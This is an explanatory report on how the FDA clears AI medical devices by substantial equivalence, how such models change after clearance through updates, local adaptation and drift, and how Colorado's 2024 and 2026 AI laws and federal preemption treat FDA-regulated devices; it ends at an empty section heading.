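# FDA clearance by equivalence and AI medical devices that change after clearance

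## How AI devices are cleared and how they change afterwards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including a good deal of software. A program that marks a possible stroke on a brain scan is legally a device, as is the scanner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded some software from the device category, including programs for clinic administration, general wellness and record-keeping, and certain tools that give clinicians a recommendation and let them check its basis. The FDA generally calls a device "AI-enabled" when at least one of its software functions uses artificial intelligence.

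AI medical devices reach the market through the same FDA channels as other devices, such as hip implants. In those channels, the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. But AI models often change after review, as makers retrain them and hospitals adjust them. The patients whose data they process also change. Some state AI laws exempt FDA-regulated devices from their requirements, so it matters whether the FDA's finding still holds for the product in use.

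### The three routes

Since 1976 federal law has sorted medical devices into three classes by how much control is needed to give "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective. Class I devices carry low risk and need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA and reports of adverse events. Class II devices carry moderate risk and also need special controls, such as performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III is for devices for which neither kind of control is known to be enough. A new device starts in class III unless the FDA finds it equivalent to an existing device in a lower class.

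A device that stays in class III typically needs premarket approval, which requires its maker to show with clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

510(k) clearance is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling a device and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device. If the FDA agrees, the new device falls into the same class as the predicate and must meet the same requirements.

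De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA judges the device without comparing it to another and creates a new device type, and later makers can then name the first device as their predicate. The FDA created a type this way in February 2023 for machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images, but did not publish the order until June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). That type comes with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorizes with the device and which lists future changes the maker may make without a new submission.

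The FDA's 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*, describes the 510(k) standard as comparative and the premarket approval standard as an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. It adds that a 510(k) decision relies in part on the agency's earlier finding about the predicate. If the predicate was also cleared through 510(k), that finding relied in part on a still earlier one.

### How the FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

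Congress wrote the test for substantial equivalence into law in 1990. A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. A device with the same intended use but significantly different technological characteristics also qualifies if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and is shown to be as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA reviewers apply the parts of this test in a fixed order, shown in the Digital Medicine Society's *510k Decision Making Flowchart*.

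The FDA cleared TRIOS Dx, a program from the dental company 3Shape, in April 2026 under the number K260082. It analyzes three-dimensional scans of the inside of the mouth for tooth decay, tooth wear, gum recession and plaque.

The reviewers begin with the predicate, which must be legally on the market. 3Shape named Dental Monitoring's software as its predicate, which had reached the market through the De Novo route, according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics in *April 2026* (2026). The software works from photographs that patients take of their own teeth.

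The two devices must also have the same intended use. They can differ in the patients they serve or the disease they address and still meet this requirement, unless the difference affects safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison cannot settle. To clear TRIOS Dx, the FDA had to accept that helping a dentist find problems in a scan and helping a dentist follow a patient through photographs count as the same intended use. How broadly the FDA describes a use therefore has a large effect on whether a device can be cleared by equivalence, before anyone looks at its performance.

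The reviewers then compare the technology. If the materials, design, energy source and other features do not differ significantly, a description of the similarities is usually enough. A description was very unlikely to be enough for TRIOS Dx, because a scan from a handheld device and a photograph from a phone are different inputs.

Where the technology differs, the reviewers ask whether it raises *different questions* of safety and effectiveness. A new device may perform worse than its predicate without raising a different question. For example, a missed cavity is the same kind of failure whether the program missed it in a scan or a photograph. A dental program that also chose and delivered a treatment would raise questions that did not apply to the predicate, so it would fail this test however accurate it was.

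The reviewers turn to performance only after that. They decide whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and then whether the data show equivalence. For an AI program, the data are usually its results on a set of cases whose correct answers are known. The FDA expects more evidence when there are greater differences that could affect safety or effectiveness. But when technologies differ, the law allows the agency to request only the minimum information that would support a finding of equivalence.

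A device fails the equivalence review and stays in class III if it has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. Its maker must then seek premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, a De Novo classification. If the device failed only because the data were insufficient, the maker can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

510(k) review is a substantive check, at least for software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from this review under certain conditions. Liz Carey reported the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA had looked at every submission it cleared under one product code for such software over several years. It had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of weak test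 methods or results, even though many of the makers already had an earlier authorization for similar software.

The petition had treated a maker's past clearances as a sign that its later devices could do without review. In the same letter, the FDA answered that a finding about one device and one predicate "does not automatically translate" into a conclusion about the maker's future devices, its competence with them or the process it would follow. The agency was writing about new products. A retrained version of an old product is more similar to the cleared device, and the maker knows it far better, but the same reasoning applies because reviewers looked at one device, one predicate and one set of test results.

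### How many AI devices there are

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, which covered decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list includes 42 authorizations from 1995 through 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone.

Nearly all AI devices that the FDA has authorized came through 510(k). Of the 1,430 authorized through December 2025, 1,376 (96%) had 510(k) clearance, according to a study by Kaiser Permanente radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Three-quarters of the devices were for radiology. From April to June 2026, the FDA authorized 86 AI devices, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

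These totals are approximate. On its page for the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA explains that it finds entries mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. A device whose summary never mentions AI can be missing. The FDA also adds older decisions late, so counts for the same year differ a little between studies. These gaps affect the share of devices that came through 510(k) much less than they affect the total.

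### Four kinds of change

People often use "learn" and "evolve" for at least four kinds of change in AI devices, which call for different safeguards. A simple way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the same head scan twice to a program that flags bleeding.

A **locked model** gives the same answer to the same input until its maker releases a new version. The new version may give a different answer, and any difference will appear in every hospital that installs it. AI devices ordinarily change this way. Twelve of the 84 clearances that Innolitics counted for the second quarter of 2026 were Special 510(k)s, a shorter form of review for a maker's changes to its own cleared device. The changes went well beyond bug fixes, and some altered the model's outputs or the patients it was for. In a Special 510(k), the maker's earlier version can serve as the predicate. Other updates reach hospitals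 without a new submission, because the maker judges them too minor to need one or because a PCCP covers them.

A **model adapted to each hospital** may give different answers to the same scan at two hospitals on the same day, because the maker or the hospital has changed it locally. They may have changed only the score above which the program raises an alert, or they may have changed the model's internal parameters by training it on local scans. Each copy can be locked, but one clearance then has to cover many versions of the model, most of which the reviewers never saw.

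With **continuous learning**, the model adjusts itself as cases come in, so a hospital may get different answers for the same case a few days apart, even though nobody has released an update. There is no finished version to test before the model is used on patients, and a bad batch of data can do harm before anyone has checked it.

In the remaining case, the model stays the same but its performance shifts because the scans change. This is called **drift**. It can happen when the hospital buys another scanner, its patients get older, or doctors start ordering the scan for milder symptoms. Drift triggers no submission, because the maker has altered nothing. Doctors cannot be relied on to notice it either. The petition that the FDA refused in April claimed that radiologists can readily detect, by looking at the images, changes that could affect safety. The FDA disagreed, and Carey gives the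 agency's example of breast screening, where a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

Few if any cleared devices appear to learn continuously, though the evidence is indirect. The FDA publishes no figure, and its list does not record whether a model is locked. When the agency first proposed rules for AI software in 2019, it described the AI products it had authorized up to then as typically locked before they went on sale. The law has loosened only a little since. A significant change still needs a new submission unless a PCCP covers it, and a PCCP has to describe the planned changes and how the maker will assess them, which is hard to do for open-ended learning. Only 12 of the 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a PCCP. So the practical problem today is mostly one of updates, local versions and drift, though public debate often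 centers on devices that learn continuously.

### When a clearance would still hold

A 510(k) clearance is a finding about one version of a model, at one time. Whether it also holds for a later version is partly a matter of measurement, and a little notation helps to show what one would have to measure. Let S(v, t) stand for how well version v performs on the patients a hospital sees at time t. Performance might mean sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the program catches. The clearance file gives an estimate of S(v1, t0), the original version on patients like those in the original test. What a patient cares about is S(v2, t1), the current version on today's patients. The gap between them splits into two parts:

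S(v2, t1) − S(v1, t0) = [S(v2, t1) − S(v1, t1)] + [S(v1, t1) − S(v1, t0)]

The left bracket is the effect of the update, measured with both versions on today's patients. The right bracket is drift, the change in the old version's performance as its patients change. Suppose the program caught 90% of bleeds when the FDA cleared it, new scanners lowered that to 84%, and a retrained version catches 88%. The update gained four percentage points, but the device is still two points worse than the one the FDA cleared, so a maker could correctly report a gain and a critic could correctly report a loss.

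The example also shows why a common shortcut, running the new version on the old test cases, can mislead. This measures S(v2, t0) − S(v1, t0), which equals the effect of the update today only if the change in patients affects both versions' performance equally. Retraining on recent scans is meant to make the change affect the two versions differently.

For the original finding to carry over to a later version, several things would have to be true. The new version must keep the same intended use and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Its performance on current patients must not fall below the standard by more than a stated *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that still counts as "not worse". The standard itself must already have been chosen, because comparing the same model with the original predicate, the version that the FDA cleared or last month's release can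 give different results. If performance varies between hospitals, an average across all of them is not enough to show that the finding holds where the model performs worst.

Each of these conditions can fail, and a study could detect the failure. The study would need to run both versions of the model on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses from the places where the device is used.

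## What state AI laws excuse when the FDA regulates a device

A hospital can compare the old and new versions of a model only if it knows the model has changed. A state AI law could require the maker to tell the hospital. Colorado's legislature has written such a law twice, in 2024 and 2026, and both times excused products that the FDA regulates. The two clauses differ on whether the FDA must have reviewed the product, which matters for software that changes.

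### Colorado's first clause: systems that an agency has cleared

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. It covered any AI system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision with a significant effect on a person's access to health care, work, housing or certain other services. Developers of these systems and the businesses that use them, which the act calls deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. Most deployers also had to write an impact assessment for each system at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. A deployer that found its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

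A deliberate change counted as a substantial modification only if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A retrained model that missed more strokes, but equally across groups, would not have triggered a new assessment. Changes from continuous learning did not count either if the deployer had planned for them in its first assessment and the technical documentation included them. Such a plan resembled a PCCP, except that no agency had to authorize it.

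The act exempted people from all of these duties insofar as they developed, deployed or substantially modified a system that a federal agency had "approved, authorized, certified, cleared, developed, or granted". It named the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as examples.

The clause is ambiguous about updates. On one reading, anyone who modifies a system the FDA has cleared stays exempt. On another, a modified system is no longer the one the FDA cleared, so the exemption lapses unless the agency has cleared the new version or authorized the change in advance. The first reading fits the words better, because the clause lists modification among the exempt activities, and listing it would achieve little if every modification ended the exemption. But the act placed the burden of proof on whoever claimed an exemption, so a maker would have had to show the attorney general a clearance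 and explain how it related to the version in use.

The act exempted FDA-cleared systems whether or not the agency had considered discrimination, but it set conditions on exemptions based on some other federal oversight. A neighboring clause exempted systems that complied with federal standards only if those standards were "substantially equivalent or more stringent" than the act's own requirements. (Here the phrase compares two sets of legal duties and is unrelated to the 510(k) test.) The exemption for banks had a similar condition, and it also applied only if their regulators required regular audits for discrimination.

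### Colorado's second clause: devices subject to oversight

The 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts, and the legislature later moved its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and a federal court suspended enforcement, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). A replacement bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

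The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It replaces the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments with requirements for documents, notices and a chance for human review. These requirements apply when "automated decision-making technology" materially influences a decision about health care, employment, insurance or one of four other areas. A program that classifies a scan as a likely stroke could qualify, because the act includes classifying and ranking among the ways the technology can influence a decision.

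The new device clause, section 6-1-1708(4) of the state code, exempts any "medical device subject to oversight" by the FDA from sections 1701 to 1706. It also exempts research and development that drug and device makers conduct under the agency's oversight. The clause no longer includes the word "cleared", and the act does not define "oversight".

The FDA has authority over a product because it is legally a device, whether or not the agency has cleared it. On the natural reading, the clause therefore covers many products that the FDA has never reviewed, including most class I devices, which go on sale without a 510(k). It also covers devices in clinical trials and devices whose makers should have sought clearance but did not. In that last case, a maker could break federal law and keep its state exemption. A court might avoid this odd result by reading "oversight" as active supervision, but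 "subject to" points toward the broader meaning.

The new wording makes clear that the exemption covers updated devices, which the old wording left open. A retrained model is still a medical device subject to FDA oversight, so its maker stays exempt even if no one at the agency has seen the new version. The new clause has no equivalent of the old rule on burden of proof.

The exemption does not cover software that Congress has removed from the device category, such as certain decision aids for clinicians. A company could therefore owe update notices for this lower-risk software but not for its cleared stroke detector.

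A separate exemption narrows that gap. Section 1708(3) exempts health care providers, insurers and others covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA from the same six sections. It also exempts their contractors ("business associates") for services to them. A provider qualifies only if it operates from a location in Colorado, and it must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can include in its other notices. A Denver hospital that uses a stroke program is therefore exempt on both grounds, and so is the program's maker if it works as the hospital's business associate.

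The device clause matters most in cases the HIPAA clause does not cover, such as a maker that is not a business associate or a device that an out-of-state clinic uses on Coloradans. It also applies to employment decisions, which the HIPAA clause excludes. A hospital that used a scoring tool to judge job applicants' fitness would ordinarily owe them notice and review, but if the tool were a medical device, the device clause would excuse the hospital.

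Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption shrank. Ropes & Gray describes the new device clause as similar to the old one. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) calls the new health care exemptions narrower and warns organizations not to rely on their earlier analysis. Both are partly right. The new clause covers more devices because it does not depend on clearance, but it excuses them from less. The 2024 clause exempted devices from the entire act, while the new one leaves a section on liability in force.

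### What the 2026 exemption removes and what it leaves

| Section | What it contains | Does it apply to an FDA-regulated device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1701 | Definitions, including "material update" | No |
| 1702 | Developers' documentation, update notices and version records | No |
| 1703 | Deployers' records | No |
| 1704 | Notice to consumers before a decision and after an adverse one | No |
| 1705 | Correction of personal data; human review | No |
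| 1706 | Enforcement by the attorney general, with a 60-day chance to fix violations | No |
| 1707 | Liability for discrimination, and its division between developer and deployer | Yes |

Two of the excused duties deal directly with changing models. The first is to give notice of a *material update*. The act defines this as an update, patch, release, revision or new version, including changes to "model parameters" and default settings, that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect outputs or performance in a way relevant to the intended use. Retraining changes a model's parameters, so retraining that raises the share of bleeds a detector catches from 84% to 88% would normally meet the definition. So would changing the default score at which the program raises an alarm. Routine maintenance and bug fixes do not count if they don't change relevant performance. A developer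 must tell each deployer about a material update within a reasonable time. It can do this through public release notes if it also notifies deployers directly that the notes are out.

The second duty is to keep records. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and their update notices for at least three years. Deployers must keep the records they need to show compliance, which may include version identifiers. A patient who receives an adverse decision can ask for the name and version number of the system that influenced it. Someone could later use those records to identify which model read a particular scan.

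These duties would not establish whether an update is safe, because the act does not require a developer to test the new version on recent patients, or to give deployers the results if it does. Drift triggers neither a notice nor an FDA submission. The notice would only tell a hospital that it has a reason to test, and the Colorado General Assembly has exempted FDA-regulated devices from that requirement.

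Enforcement will be mild at first for products that remain covered. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set an October 26 hearing on rules to clarify the duties of developers and deployers. An interim draft of October 6 kept the January 1 start, and the department said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Even companies that owe the notices from which device makers are exempt may therefore provide little notice for a while.

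Section 1707 still applies to devices. It provides that developers and deployers can face claims under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when covered technology materially influences a decision, and it divides fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or contracted for. The section also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

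Section 1707 depends on terms such as "covered ADMT" and "consequential decision", which section 1701 defines, but the device clause sets section 1701 aside. A device maker could argue that, without those definitions, its product is not covered technology and section 1707 does not apply to it. The argument would probably not defeat a discrimination claim, because Colorado's anti-discrimination law applies independently and section 1707 preserves liability under other state law. The argument could still matter for the division of fault and the ban on shifting costs.

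Section 1707 lets a developer keep a contract term that shifts the cost of unintended uses to the deployer, but only if the developer "complied with section 6-1-1702", which covers documentation and update notices. The device clause makes that section inapplicable but does not deem device makers compliant with it, although the act uses that language for insurers. A cautious maker that wants this protection might therefore document its updates and send the notices voluntarily.

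Discrimination is only a small part of what can go wrong with an update. If a retrained model misses more bleeds in all patients, section 1707 does not help an injured patient, who would have to turn to ordinary negligence or product liability law.

### How other states treat medical software

A state can use three legal tools to give companies credit for other oversight, and the 2024 Colorado act contained all of them. An exemption removes the duty. A presumption keeps the duty but assumes the company met it unless the state proves otherwise. The act gave this presumption to companies that followed its own documentation and assessment rules. A defense applies after a violation, and the company must prove it. The act provided one for companies that found and fixed a problem themselves and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk. Only the exemption depended on what the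 FDA or another federal agency had done.

Most other states do not give FDA regulation comparable weight. The entries below draw on Manatt Health, Snell & Wilmer's account of Colorado's psychotherapy law, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

| Law | Treatment of FDA-regulated software | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2026 decision-technology act | Excused from six sections | Exemption |
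| Colorado, 2026 psychotherapy act (HB 26-1195) | Exceptions for training, research and wellness tools; none listed for FDA devices | No deference |
| Vermont, 2026 mental-health law | Allowed if a professional prescribes or recommends it | No deference; a condition of use |
| Utah, AI Policy Act as amended in 2025 | Safe harbor for companies that follow recognized compliance frameworks | Safe harbor not tied to the FDA |
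| Texas, Responsible AI Act, in force since January 2026 | Discrimination claims require intent | No deference |
| California, automated-decision rules from January 2027 | Medical devices are not among the technologies that the definition of ADMT excludes | No deference |
| Virginia, 2025 bill | The governor vetoed it as "burdensome" | No law |

Vermont's law differs from Colorado's. It allows mental health professionals to use HIPAA-compliant AI tools if the professionals work within their scope of practice and review and approve the services. It also allows the use of software that is itself a medical device if a professional prescribes or recommends it, so FDA regulation does not remove the need for professional judgment. The law otherwise bars companies from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a professional provides the services or they are part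 of a supervised study.

Colorado took the stricter line in the same session with its psychotherapy act, in force since August 2026. The act forbids providers to let AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless the provider takes part in the same live conversation. An FDA-cleared program that delivers therapy by chat would be exempt from Colorado's general AI act, but it appears that it would still come under the psychotherapy act. The legislature apparently trusted federal device oversight more when writing general rules on automated decisions than when regulating a specific practice.

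California's rules start on the same day as Colorado's and apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). That act excludes most patient information protected by HIPAA. So California's rules also reach few hospital devices, but because of the kind of data involved, not because the FDA regulates the devices.

A bad update would rarely violate Texas's discrimination rule. If a company retrains a model and the model begins to miss disease more often in women, the company has violated the rule only if it meant to discriminate. This is true whether or not the FDA regulates the software.

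### When courts set state law aside

A state legislature can choose to exempt medical devices, as Colorado's did. Federal law can also override state law, which is called *preemption*. Under a clause Congress wrote in 1976, a state may not impose a requirement on a medical device that differs from, or adds to, a federal requirement for that device, if the state requirement concerns safety, effectiveness or another matter that the federal one covers. Two Supreme Court cases show that preemption depends on the device's route to market.

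Lora Lohr's pacemaker, which the FDA had cleared through 510(k), failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue the maker under Florida law. It reasoned that 510(k) review focuses on equivalence to an older device, and that the FDA had not required the pacemaker to take any particular form for safety reasons. Her suit therefore did not contradict any specific federal requirement.

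A balloon catheter with FDA premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a procedure. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that his claims could not proceed, because the FDA had judged the device's own safety and effectiveness and required the maker to build it with almost no deviation from the approved design. A patient could still sue over a breach of the FDA's requirements, under state duties that parallel them.

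Nearly all authorized AI devices were cleared through 510(k), so *Lohr* is the usual starting point for a patient injured by one. The reasoning in *Riegel* also applies poorly to software that keeps changing, because the maker in that case was protected on the ground that the FDA had approved the design and the maker could not freely change it.

Colorado's exemption goes further than preemption would have required. Under the FDA's regulation, federal law generally does not preempt state requirements that apply to other products as well as devices, such as electrical codes and unfair trade rules. Colorado's act also covers software for lending, hiring and housing, and the state enforces it as a consumer protection law. Even without the exemption, the act would probably have survived a preemption challenge from the maker of a 510(k) device.

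Courts can treat the special controls on class II devices as federal requirements that displace state law if the controls are specific enough. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court blocked a claim about a tampon's warning label because the FDA had regulated the warning in detail. Each De Novo decision on a new type of AI device sets special controls, so a maker could raise the same argument about the matters those controls cover.

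The second comes from *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which patients alleged that a consultant had misled the FDA to win clearance for bone screws. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because policing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's job. A patient who argued only that a maker should have filed a new 510(k) for an update would face a similar objection. The patient would do better to argue that the update was defective or that the maker failed to warn about it.

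### Federal moves against state AI laws

Since late 2025 the federal government has been trying to narrow state AI laws in general, without special attention to devices. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it judged too burdensome and told the Commerce Department to evaluate them by March 2026. Manatt Health reported in its newsletter on the second quarter that the evaluation had not appeared and that the Justice Department had not acted beyond the Colorado case. In June two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on the development of AI models.

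In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement warning that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which it enforces, may preempt even Colorado's 2026 act. According to Arnold & Porter, the commission objects that the act's liability provisions pressure developers to alter what their models produce.

Those provisions are section 1707, which the device clause leaves in place. A policy statement cannot displace a state law by itself. If a court accepted the commission's view, however, the act's one remaining substantive obligation for FDA-regulated devices would no longer apply, though Colorado's older anti-discrimination law would remain.

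### The device industry's case for deference

AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, gives two main arguments for deference. The first is that makers already report to the FDA when devices cause harm, so state reporting would duplicate the work. The second is that the FDA already controls changes to cleared devices, so a state rule on updates would regulate the same changes twice. A further, practical argument is that if many states defined a material update differently, a maker might delay a useful correction while its lawyers worked out which notices to send, or send hospitals so many notices that staff stopped reading them.

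The argument is partly right. Federal quality rules already require makers to document design changes and keep the records, and stand-alone medical software must carry a version number. Colorado's record-keeping duty for developers would add little for a company that follows those rules. The argument about reporting fits the 2024 act better than the 2026 act that replaced it. The 2024 act would have required reports of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, in addition to the reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that makers must send the FDA. The 2026 act requires no incident reports to the state.

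The point about changes is weaker, because the two systems require notice to different parties. The FDA's rules determine when a maker must submit a changed device to the agency again. Colorado's rule would have required notice to the hospital. Even when a maker correctly concludes that an update needs no new submission, the update can change the number of false alarms enough that a radiology department would want to know before using it.

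The FDA's process has no real counterpart to state requirements for notifying patients. The agency regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to doctors and the states, so a clearance does not oblige a hospital to tell anyone that software helped to read a scan. There is more overlap on human review, because many cleared imaging programs assist a radiologist who reads the scan anyway. For those programs, Colorado's right to review would often repeat what has already happened. But Colorado requires more than a doctor's involvement. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, have the power to overturn the decision and not default to the system's output. The patient may ask for this review after an adverse decision, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

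Bias is the clearest example of why a finding of equivalence cannot replace the state duty. Suppose a predicate catches 92% of bleeds in men and 85% in women, and a new program does the same. A reviewer could find the new program substantially equivalent because it is as effective as its predicate, even though the gap remains. The FDA may ask for results by sex or race, but the equivalence test sets no limit on the difference between groups. An assessment under Colorado's 2024 act would have started with that difference. The 2026 act requires no such assessment of anyone, so the device exemption now removes much less protection against bias than it would have under the earlier law.

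The Colorado General Assembly had a narrower option in its 2024 text, which excused companies that complied with federal standards only where those standards matched the state's requirements. If that condition were applied to medical devices one duty at a time, it would probably excuse makers from the state's record-keeping requirements, but it would be much harder to meet for notices to hospitals about updates.

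## When a changed model needs a new FDA review

Following one update through the FDA's rules is the easiest way to test AdvaMed's claim that the agency already controls changes to cleared devices. The bleed detector discussed earlier fell from 90% to 84% on new scanners and reached 88% after retraining. Its maker might file a new 510(k), release the update on its own judgment, or release it under a PCCP if the FDA has already authorized one that covers the change.

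### The decision a maker takes alone

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a maker to submit a new 510(k) before significantly changing a device. Significant changes include major changes in intended use and any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Because of the word "could", a maker needs a new 510(k) whenever a significant effect is possible, even if its own tests later find none.

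The regulation does not define "significantly", and the FDA acknowledges that it and makers sometimes read the word differently. Its main advice on software is the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a nonbinding document that the FDA still lists as final. The advice begins with the maker's purpose. A maker that changes its software in order to significantly improve clinical outcomes, or to reduce a known risk, probably needs a new 510(k). Other makers work through a flowchart:

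| Question | What a yes means | Answer for the retrained bleed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | Record it | No |
| Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared version? | Record it | Probably not |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control? | New 510(k) | Possibly: a missed bleed can kill, though a radiologist also reads the scan |
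| Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) | Probably not |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | Yes, most likely |

If no answer calls for a new 510(k), the maker records its reasoning and releases the update.

The FDA's examples of changes that only restore a device's cleared performance are mostly fixes for coding errors. In one, laboratory software cut a barcode short at an invalid character, although its specification said how to handle such characters. A maker that wanted to avoid a submission might argue that retraining the bleed detector also only restores cleared performance, but the detector has no such error. Its performance fell through drift, and retraining would not bring it all the way back to the cleared level.

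In the FDA's example closest to retraining, the maker of an intensive care monitor improves the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms. The change affects how many of these rhythms the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. The FDA says this change needs a new 510(k), and by the same reasoning the bleed detector needs one too.

The rule covers improvements as well as losses, so the maker needs clearance to raise the detector's sensitivity from 84% to 88%, but not to leave it at 84%, because drift doesn't require a submission. If hospitals see 1,000 bleeds while the FDA reviews the update, the old version will miss 160 of them, compared with 120 for the new one.

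Smaller changes are harder to classify because the FDA gives no number at which an effect becomes significant. If retraining had raised detection from 84% to 84.5%, the maker could reasonably have decided that no new 510(k) was needed. But two of the FDA's examples about blood analyzers suggest that it would need one. A maker that speeds up its analyzer by 20% by shortening the chemical reaction should file, while one that gains 5% by moving samples to the machine faster can just record the change. The distinction is whether the change could alter the test result, and retraining a model nearly always could. The FDA also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the maker claims the same performance. None of its examples covers retraining, which can alter every parameter in a model without changing any code.

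If a maker's risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must file for a new review even if every routine test goes well. If the maker decides not to file and a later test gives an unexpected result, the maker should go through the flowchart again.

When a maker concludes that it does not need a new 510(k), it keeps the analysis in its own files instead of sending it to the FDA, although an FDA inspector can ask to see it. The agency may also learn of the change when the maker next files a 510(k), which should describe earlier changes to anything the original submission covered. Makers of devices with premarket approval have to list such changes in periodic reports to the FDA, but the agency describes no similar report for 510(k) devices. There is therefore no public record of how many AI updates makers have released on their own judgment.

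The FDA limits that judgment by saying the maker should compare each new version with the one in its most recently cleared 510(k), and file once the combined effect of its changes becomes significant. If five releases each lose one percentage point, the maker should assess a loss of five points. A maker that compares each release only with the one before it can miss this gradual decline. The safeguard depends on the maker applying it honestly, and the reference point moves each time the FDA clears a new version.

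### Agreeing on changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker avoid the delay and some of the uncertainty. The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, the FDA can approve or clear a plan for a device, and changes consistent with the plan then need no new submission, even if they are significant. The FDA has since added this exception to its regulations, including the one on 510(k) changes.

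Under section 515C, a planned change must also keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include labeling, performance requirements and notices for when the device does not work as intended.

The section covers all kinds of devices, but the FDA's finished guidance on predetermined change control plans is for AI. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the guidance for other devices as one to complete. The current AI guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which describes each part in detail. The table applies them to the bleed detector, with invented figures.

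| Part of the plan | What the FDA wants in it | What the detector's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes that the maker can test | Retrain once a year on scans from new scanner models |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks set in advance | Test on recent scans from hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if sensitivity is at most three points below the cleared version's |
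| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Better results on new scanners may cost accuracy on old ones, so test each group separately |

To clear a device with a plan for later changes, the FDA must find it substantially equivalent with each planned modification included. The modified versions do not exist yet, so reviewers judge the data, tests and pass marks that the maker proposes to use. The clearance then covers the model the maker has tested and a procedure for making modified versions.

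The arrangement relies heavily on the maker's quality system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting a device. The FDA must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's production or quality controls break the agency's rules, but it can withhold a 510(k) clearance on those grounds only if there is a substantial likelihood that the violations will potentially present a serious risk to human health.

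### Which changes qualify

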